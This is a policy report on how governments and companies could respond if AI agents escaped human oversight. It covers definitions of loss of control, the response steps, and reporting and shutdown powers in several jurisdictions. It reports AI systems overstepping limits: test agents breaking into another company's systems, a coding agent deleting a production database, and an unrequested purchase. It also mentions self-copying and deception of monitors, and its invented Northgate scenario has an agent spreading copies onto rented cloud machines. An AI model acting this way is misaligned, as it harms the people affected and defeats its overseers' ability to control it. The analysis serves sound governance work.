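# Can governments and companies respond if AI systems escape human oversight? The mechanisms and the evidence

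## What losing oversight means and what a response requires

AI companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that use tools, accounts or other software to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. The people who run an agent can ordinarily watch it and switch it off. How governments and companies could respond if those people lost that ability was a mostly theoretical question until July 2026, when agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Possible responses include laws that make developers report dangerous events, powers to order a shutdown, company promises to pause, and agreements between rivals to halt together. Some of these exist and others are only proposals. All of them depend on what people mean by oversight and its loss.

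### Oversight

Meaningful human oversight means that people can see what an AI system is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, and change or stop it in time to matter. Twenty-two countries endorsed this idea in September 2026, declaring that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

European lawmakers went into more detail. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text as consolidated in July 2026, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes some systems for identifying people remotely by their bodies or faces. The provider must build and supply such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must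 also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The safe state matters because a system that halts halfway through a bank transfer may do more damage than one that finishes. For remote identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, includes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A company can therefore put a trained person in front of a stop button and still have very little oversight. Article 14 also assumes that the stop command can reach the system, which is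 reasonable for a product at a known address but much less so for software that can copy itself.

### Loss of control

There is no agreed definition of loss of control, and the differences between the leading candidates have practical effects.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control broadly as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, which requires that systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead said "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear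 whether a disaster that people could eventually end at enormous expense would count, as it does under the 2026 wording.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that, read literally, this wording covers incidents that have already happened. One coding system wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such mishaps.

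Their own proposal, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is to sort cases by degree. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic cost standing in for both. Three bands came out:

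- **Deviation** is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. It ends at about $1.4 billion, a figure the team took from a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level event and adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and total. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

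The scheme provides useful vocabulary but is rather weak as a measurement tool. Because the team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, their chart cannot distinguish a low-cost problem that nobody can get rid of from a costly accident that ends within hours, and those two call for very different responses. The 12 data points are also hypothetical scenarios rather than real events. The bands are still useful, though. Apollo Research argued in its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that mixing up the degrees invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones.

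For anyone planning a response, choosing a definition of loss of control also means choosing a trigger, a condition set in advance that requires or permits someone to act. The 2026 report's definition makes a poor trigger because the easy chance to stop the system has gone by the time regaining control is extremely costly. RAND's definition can apply while the off switch still works. It is therefore more practical to define loss of control broadly, as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system.

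### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse differs from loss of oversight because a person is still in charge. If a fraudster uses an AI system to write scam letters, the system is doing what the fraudster wants, so others can respond by closing the fraudster's account and calling the police.

Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate out. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly made the distinction in its brief on the Hugging Face incident, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quoted at length. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and making it more competent usually helps. But when a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, which researchers call misalignment, more competence can make matters worse.

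Misalignment is not the same as loss of control, though. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) noted in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may still control an unaligned system if their safety measures are good enough. Stix and colleagues pointed out that a malfunction could also cause a loss of control, even if the system has no conflicting goal. Misuse can lead to loss of control too, if someone deliberately instructs a system to escape oversight. In each case, control is lost when nobody can direct, constrain or stop the system any longer. Responders can therefore judge whether this has happened without first establishing the cause, which may take weeks.

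### Three situations

The simplest case is a system that misbehaves on its developer's own servers. The developer has the logs, owns the machines and employs the people who can turn them off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts such events in its lowest class, which needs no measures beyond a single data centre. The main difficulties are noticing in time and being willing to act.

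Responding becomes much harder once copies are running outside the developer's control, because someone has to find them, and the machines may belong to a cloud company (a firm that rents out computers), a foreign business or ordinary households. Gruetzemacher expects the necessary response to escalate sharply rather than gradually. If shutting down one data centre is not enough, he thinks shutting down two or three is unlikely to be. His next class of measures includes shutting down cloud regions and cutting networks, which works only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. The step after that is to shut down power and production, which would harm perhaps billions of people. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are outside the developer's control from the start because the developer cannot recall them. In February 2026, the *International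 AI Safety Report 2026* still described the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust self-copying as large, but noted that the relevant skills were improving.

In the third situation, organisations gradually hand over more decisions to AI systems without any crisis. Their staff lose the skill to check those decisions, and eventually nobody can run the organisation without the system. Gruetzemacher calls this slow capture. Some early evidence of the skill loss comes from a clinical study summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI-assisted diagnosis. Safety engineers have seen this pattern in older industries. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a control system can become inadequate well before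 anything fails, and the early signals come from regular audits and checks on every change to the system, so a lack of audits is itself a warning sign.

Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of response. Against a system that works to undermine control, he wants deliberate escalation, with each measure staying in place until people have confirmed that the threat is gone. For accidents he prefers circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a reactor. He classes slow capture as an accident, but circuit breakers suit it badly because dependence that grows a little each quarter doesn't trigger them. A stop order (a binding instruction from a public authority to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system) would also be of little use against a system that a hospital can no longer do without. The measures that help are more routine and come earlier: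 audits, staff who keep practising the manual procedure, and limits on what the system may decide.

### Five steps, and one invented incident

Any response to a sudden event requires five steps: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, ordering a stop, carrying it out, and checking that it worked. Gruetzemacher's list, which follows guidance on computer-security incidents from the American standards body NIST, covers detection, confirmation, containment, removing the threat, and recovery. It doesn't treat deciding and ordering as separate steps, presumably because a firm that defends its own network already has the authority to shut it down. With AI, the person who sees the problem and the person who has the authority to act on it can work for different organisations in different countries.

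Suppose a fictitious developer called Northgate uses an AI agent to maintain its software overnight. One morning, a finance clerk queries a bill from a foreign cloud company for machines that nobody remembers ordering. An engineer investigates only because of the bill, and finds copies of the agent running on the machines.

The head of engineering has to decide how to respond. The machines could be part of a forgotten test, an employee's private project or the work of an agent acting outside its instructions, and these are hard to tell apart in the first hour. Switching off the agent on Northgate's own systems will interrupt a service that two hospitals use. Northgate's safety policy doesn't specify how sure she has to be. She waits until noon, then decides to stop everything.

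She can easily order the shutdown inside the company, but she has to ask the cloud company to turn off the rented machines. It is already night there, and the duty desk, which has never handled such a request, asks for a signed letter. Northgate's regulator could issue a stop order, but it has no authority outside the country. At six in the evening the cloud company accepts the letter and turns the machines off.

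Her staff then compare the cloud company's list of machines with the payment records, replace every password the agent had held, and keep the agent off while they search. Around midnight they find another copy in a storage account. It isn't running, but it could have been. If Northgate had restored the service at half past six, under pressure from the hospitals, the incident might well have begun again. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about much larger emergencies, arguing that people who lift containment before they have removed the threat face the same emergency again.

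### What makes a mechanism credible

A mechanism is credible if those who rely on it have good reason to expect that someone will use it when they need it and that it will work. The four tests are whether someone has the legal authority, the practical ability and the incentive to use it, and whether anyone has used or rehearsed it before.

Northgate's regulator had legal authority over Northgate but no practical means of reaching the foreign machines. The cloud company could reach them but had no clear duty to act, and it had reason to fear a lawsuit if it cut off a paying customer by mistake. Northgate had the right and the ability to stop its own servers at nine in the morning, but it had reason to wait because a shutdown would have affected two hospitals and a good deal of revenue. Nobody had practised any of these steps. Scoring each party and taking the average would overstate how prepared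 they were. The steps form a chain, so one party's strength does not make up for another's weakness unless the stronger party can take over the weaker one's step.

Incentives are the easiest of the four to overlook because they aren't written into any statute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards when those are slow or expensive to build. But incentives can also improve. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will authorise a shutdown more readily if they know the damage will be manageable. If the two hospitals had had a tested manual fallback, the shutdown decision at noon would have been more like the one at half past nine.

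Rehearsals are good evidence of ability because they show whether the phone numbers work and the switch works as documented. They are much weaker evidence of incentive, because a company doesn't lose customers in an exercise. Past use is better evidence of both, but a company that once halted a minor product for a weekend has not shown that it would halt its main product for six months.

### Is the risk worth special machinery?

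Many experts doubt that AI systems will escape human oversight. Some think the systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Existing research gives these doubts some support. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception and self-copying, and judged the overall case only "weakly plausible". None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the two available studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence was weak even though the selection of studies probably favoured striking results.

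The objection that "loss of control" is vague is also reasonable. If experts cannot agree on what the term means, a law that uses it may cover a botched online purchase but not a catastrophe. Emergency powers cost money, false alarms do harm, and officials may misuse a power to shut down computers. Regulators also have other AI risks to address, some much better documented.

Uuk and colleagues do not draw the sceptical conclusion. They use "plausible" to grade the quality of evidence, not to estimate probability, and they covered systems available up to mid-2025. A year later, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).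 That partly answers the complaint about artificial tests. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and the panel made no such prediction, but the panel also did not accept uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

The more general reply is that people judge preparation by expected cost, as they do with fire brigades. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an incident, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of preparing, including false alarms. Preparation is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident has a 1% yearly chance and would cause a loss of $1.4 billion, the bottom of Apollo's middle band, and that preparation would prevent half the loss. Spending up to $7 million a year would then be justified.

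If the plan would not work, *r* is close to zero and the plan is not worth adopting, however large the catastrophe. The calculation also favours some measures more than others. Contact lists, reporting duties and a tested off switch cost little and do little harm in a false alarm, so even a small probability justifies them. Shutting down power grids in a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, so the sceptics seem right to demand much better evidence for such an order. Gruetzemacher, who thinks that such measures should exist, also demands it.

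## Laws in force: who must report and who can order a stop

Most real authorities cannot issue a stop order, unlike the regulator in the Northgate story. Statutes are the best evidence of legal authority, which is one of the four tests of a credible mechanism, but they are rather poor evidence of the other three. The questions for each jurisdiction are what a developer must report, how fast, to whom, and whether anyone may then order the system shut down. EU law includes a power to stop general-purpose models, and Chinese law includes one for public AI services. American and British officials would have to use powers from laws written for other purposes.

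### The European Union

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, much as they enforce product-safety rules. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves.

The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. Under *Article 91*, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. It sent its first binding requests in August 2026. If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A formal alert from the Act's panel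 of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation.

*Article 93* contains the stop power. It lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its ordinary duties, mitigate a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article attaches no such condition to withdrawal or recall, which is odd because those measures are harsher. The difference could matter a lot in an emergency, since evaluations take time. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

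Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request made under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A company determined to keep a model running therefore faces the threat of a large fine later, but Article 93 doesn't give the Commission a way to turn off servers in the United States.

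Article 93 also doesn't clearly cover unreleased models. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing at OpenAI. If a developer lost control of an unreleased model, the Commission would have to argue that its power to demand mitigation extends to the developer's internal work. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model.

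The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no specific deadline. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign as one way to show they comply, does. A signatory that learns its model was involved in an incident must report it within two days if it caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own parameters), ten days if someone died, and 15 days if it caused serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

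Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with weapons such as biological ones. If a signatory judges a risk unacceptable, it commits to reducing the risk before going further and, if necessary, to withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model. So the company is the first party responsible for ordering a stop under the Code.

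However, loss of control is not itself a reportable incident. The reporting deadline starts only when it has a reportable consequence. If the copies that Northgate's engineer found on the foreign machines included the model's parameters, Northgate would have had five days to report them. If the agent had only rented the machines and run ordinary software there, without seriously harming anyone, Northgate might not have had to report anything.

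### The federal government in Washington

No US federal statute gives officials a power designed to stop an AI model. The closest thing to a federal policy on the most capable models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Much of the order concerns computer security.

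The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the framework would let a developer ask the government whether a model in progress counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer could also give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly bars reading the framework as authorising mandatory licensing, permits or preclearance.

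Some companies had already agreed to early access. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced voluntary agreements on 5 May between several leading developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. EY also reports that the administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation.

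Thirty days of access to a model is useful because officials might find, for example, that it deceives its testers, and a developer that had invited them in would probably want to know. But if the developer disagreed with them and released the model anyway, nothing in the framework would prevent the release. Access before release is also of limited help if an agent escapes during the developer's own tests, months earlier.

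The order does direct the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal statutes against people who use AI to break into computers, or who employ agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). This provision is aimed at misuse, and it may not help when a developer loses control of an agent. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and in such a case there may be no such person. A prosecution would also come long after the agent had done its damage.

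What remains is a set of general powers that a determined administration might stretch:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It fits a foreign developer much better than an American model on American machines.
- Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. They restrict who may have a model, and a model can misbehave without leaving the country.
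- The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from industry. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, until President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.
- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, which is a very blunt way to deal with one company's software.

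A lawyer could argue that some of these powers allow a stop order, but a judge could reject that argument. Their use in practice will show how far they reach, starting with the June 2026 order against models made by the developer Anthropic.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government, and they have largely copied one another. California came first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence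 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three cover "frontier developers", whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties fall only on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. All three also use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which is what a developer must report. It has four branches:

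- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

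Northgate's incident would probably fall outside the first three branches, since nobody was hurt and the cost was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth branch might apply, and Northgate could dispute whether the agent had deceived anyone and whether catastrophe had become materially more likely. The drafters clearly had loss of control in mind, since California's findings name it as a danger, but under their definition a developer can lose control of its model and have nothing to report until somebody is hurt.

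The emergency deadline has the same flaw. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, once it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone. Read literally, this duty applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. A model that is out of control and about to cause its first injury would qualify only under the deception branch of the definition. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law may not require it to do so before anyone is hurt, when a warning would help most.

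For other incidents, California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. Counting from reasonable belief makes the deadline stricter, because a developer can't wait for its investigators to finish before the 72 hours start.

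In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, they go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. New York is setting up an office to receive them inside its Department of Financial Services, whose staff are used to supervising large companies but not to running disaster responses.

None of these offices gains an express power to order a model shut down after receiving a report. In California, SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees who suffer retaliation for speaking up. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft mentioned the "technical ability to shut down a model", but that phrase doesn't appear in the enacted law. New York's legislature originally barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act doesn't include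 that ban.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, though the requirement resembles a licence. After notice and a hearing, Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing. That comes to $365,000 a year, which a company of this size could treat as a fee. The statement may be most useful for its contact details, since the developer must name three people whom a regulator can contact with official inquiries.

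The fines for failing to report are larger, though still small for the companies concerned. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. In all three states, every frontier developer must report, but these penalties apply only to large ones, so a smaller company with a very capable model faces no fine under these clauses if it fails to report.

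The most promising clause for anyone who wants a stop requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face the same fines. The framework must cover how they respond to critical incidents and how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If a company's framework includes a promise to halt training under certain conditions, breaking that promise violates state law. However, the company writes the framework and may change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it could drop an inconvenient promise before explaining why.

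From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish their frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must report whether it has substantially complied and where it has deviated. An annual audit won't catch an AI agent escaping control, but it might reveal that the company has never tested its emergency procedure.

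### China and the United Kingdom

China's State Council included AI security in its revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Under the plan, officials grade emergencies by severity, and higher levels of government take charge of more severe ones. The plan organises officials' work but sets no deadline for AI developers. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published an emergency-response guide for providers of generative AI services. The guide covers how to grade, prepare for, handle and review incidents, but it is advisory.

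Cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 set the binding deadlines. For incidents above a certain severity, operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and most other network operators within four. The rules cover an AI incident only if it is also a cybersecurity incident, which would surely include an agent copying itself on other people's servers.

Chinese officials can also order a stop. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, they can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they can restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency, with the State Council's approval. The 2023 measures don't apply to systems that a developer hasn't offered to the public, so China has much the same gap as the EU over models still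 in the laboratory. The gap may matter less in China, because officials there can pressure companies in ways that no statute describes. For the same reason, though, the statutes are a poor guide to what Beijing would do if the model belonged to a national champion.

The United Kingdom has a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but no law specifically about those models. The Institute depends on developers' cooperation and can't order them to do anything. The Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but by the autumn of 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

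British officials would therefore rely on older powers. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 gave operators of essential services and certain digital businesses, including cloud companies, 72 hours to report a serious incident. The regulations concern the continuity of those services, so they would not require a developer to report a model's escape if it didn't disrupt one.

The UK's broadest power to order a stop is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, security. The regulations may prohibit activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, which could include servers. Ministers can make them only if the need is urgent, existing law is insufficient and the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse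 after seven days unless Parliament approves them. On paper, this power is as strong as any in Europe, but the government did not use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it chose to rely on public-health law and a new act of Parliament.

### Deadlines and stop powers side by side

| Jurisdiction | What a developer must report | Deadline | To whom | Who may order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
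| EU | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| US federal | Nothing under Executive Order 14409 | None | No designated office | No dedicated power; general powers of uncertain reach |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Nobody under SB 53 |
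| New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | No express power in the reporting or penalty clauses |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Nobody under SB 315 |
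| China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities; sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | Regulators may suspend public AI services; State Council may approve network restrictions |
| UK | Serious disruptions to essential and some digital services | 72 hours under the 2018 regulations | Sector regulator | Ministers, through emergency regulations |

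### What a report achieves without a stop order

Critics of transparency laws like California's can fairly object that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and the wording of the laws partly supports them. California's legislators found that incident reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislators adopted nearly the same passage but kept only the monitoring, which seems to describe both laws more accurately. An office that receives a report must review it and may pass it on. The laws require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, in the reporting mechanism, whether internal use was involved, but they do not require a statement of whether the model is still running.

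The reporting deadlines are also too long to help much in containing an incident that moves as fast as software can. Northgate's lasted from morning to midnight, so the company could have met even the 24-hour deadline after the incident ended. Reports on that schedule are still useful for learning what happened.

Reports can still be useful despite this objection. Some incidents last for weeks, so a report after three days leaves plenty of time to act. A report can also reach someone with powers that the AI statute doesn't mention, such as police who can apply for a warrant. A government office can sometimes help even without a formal power. A call from one might have shortened Northgate's wait for the cloud company. Reports also add to knowledge of what goes wrong, although slowly. The first public summaries are due from California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

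A legislature could reasonably decide to require only reports. A mistaken shutdown could harm hospitals and other customers that had nothing to do with the incident, and a state emergency office has little experience judging whether a model is dangerous. The legislature might also want several years of incident data before it gives anyone the power to order a stop. But without that power, the decision stays with the developer, which has the most to lose from stopping. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and helps exercise the power to withdraw a model, so a report can at least reach someone who can act on it.

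We can't tell from a statute whether that person would act. The Commission's information requests of August 2026 suggest that it is willing to use its mildest power promptly. They are weak evidence that it would withdraw a model on which thousands of European businesses depended, since asking for documents is easy. Britain's experience during the pandemic suggests instead that governments avoid using their broadest powers when a narrower one is enough.

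It is just as hard to tell from the laws' texts whether officials would act in time. The American state laws give developers hours or days to report and require officials to review what they send, but set no deadline for the review.

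## Proposed shutdown powers and the triggers written into them

In 2026, American lawmakers and officials proposed several powers to stop a dangerous AI system, most of them after the Hugging Face breach in July. None had become law by early December. Each proposal relies heavily on its trigger, the condition that must be met before officials can use the power. Officials may be unable to act lawfully in a real emergency if the trigger is too narrow, but can shut down almost anything if it is too wide.

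### How to build a trigger

Whoever drafts a shutdown power has to choose the condition that triggers it. The condition can be a number, such as ten deaths, or a description, such as a system resisting an instruction to shut down. A number is easy to check, but a threshold of ten deaths is met only after ten people have died. A descriptive condition can be met earlier than that, though lawyers will spend longer disputing whether it has been.

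The drafter also decides how strong the evidence must be, which Northgate's safety policy did not specify. The remaining choices are who makes the decision, how long an order lasts and who reviews it.

A stricter shutdown trigger causes fewer false alarms but misses more emergencies. Suppose a government office receives 200 alarming reports a year, ten of which describe real emergencies. If the trigger requires only reasonable suspicion, officials order a shutdown in nine of the ten emergencies and in 38 of the 190 harmless cases. If it requires near certainty, they order one in five of the emergencies and in four of the harmless cases.

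The loose trigger therefore stops four more emergencies a year but causes 34 more needless shutdowns. It is the better choice if a missed emergency costs more than 8.5 times as much as a needless shutdown (34 divided by 4). If a needless shutdown costs $20 million, the loose trigger is better only if a missed emergency costs more than $170 million. If orders are short and mild, so that a needless one costs only $2 million, that threshold falls to $17 million.

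These numbers are invented, and real officials wouldn't know the equivalent figures. But the example shows that a legislature can accept a looser trigger if orders expire quickly. The looser trigger also creates a political problem, because 38 of the 47 orders issued under it are mistakes, and an official with that record might not dare to issue another.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is the closest thing to a dedicated federal power to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system.

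A company is covered if it meets two tests. First, the computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Second, the company must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

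Both tests have problems. Cloud computing tends to get cheaper, so $100 million buys more computation each year, and a model as capable as today's could later fall below the threshold. Falling prices don't affect the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The revenue test counts only revenue from "such technology". If that means the particular model, the developer of a model released this spring would not be covered, because the model earned nothing last year. The drafters probably meant a company's whole AI business. CISA could fix both tests, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year thereafter.

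Within 90 days, CISA would also have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a system down aren't due until 180 days, so companies could have to maintain a shutdown capability for three months before those standards are published.

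A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow beside the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Any of these would count:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
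- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The loss-of-control branch is much wider than its equivalent in the state laws because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. If Northgate were large enough, its runaway agent would almost certainly qualify. Read literally, the branch might also cover the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator.

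Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill sets no standard of evidence for this determination. It also doesn't let the Secretary act on an imminent danger, although several of the listed incidents are really early warnings. The order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a company might have to limit access or disable one capability before officials resorted to a full shutdown.

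The company must preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. This verification is a strength of the proposal, because most existing laws don't require a check that a stop worked.

The review clauses are weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline to rule. The order has no end date. In terms of the example above, the trigger is fairly loose and mistakes could be expensive.

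The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the larger fine could take more than a third of its daily revenue. No state fine is nearly as large. CISA must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it fines anyone, which takes time, but it can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

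### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

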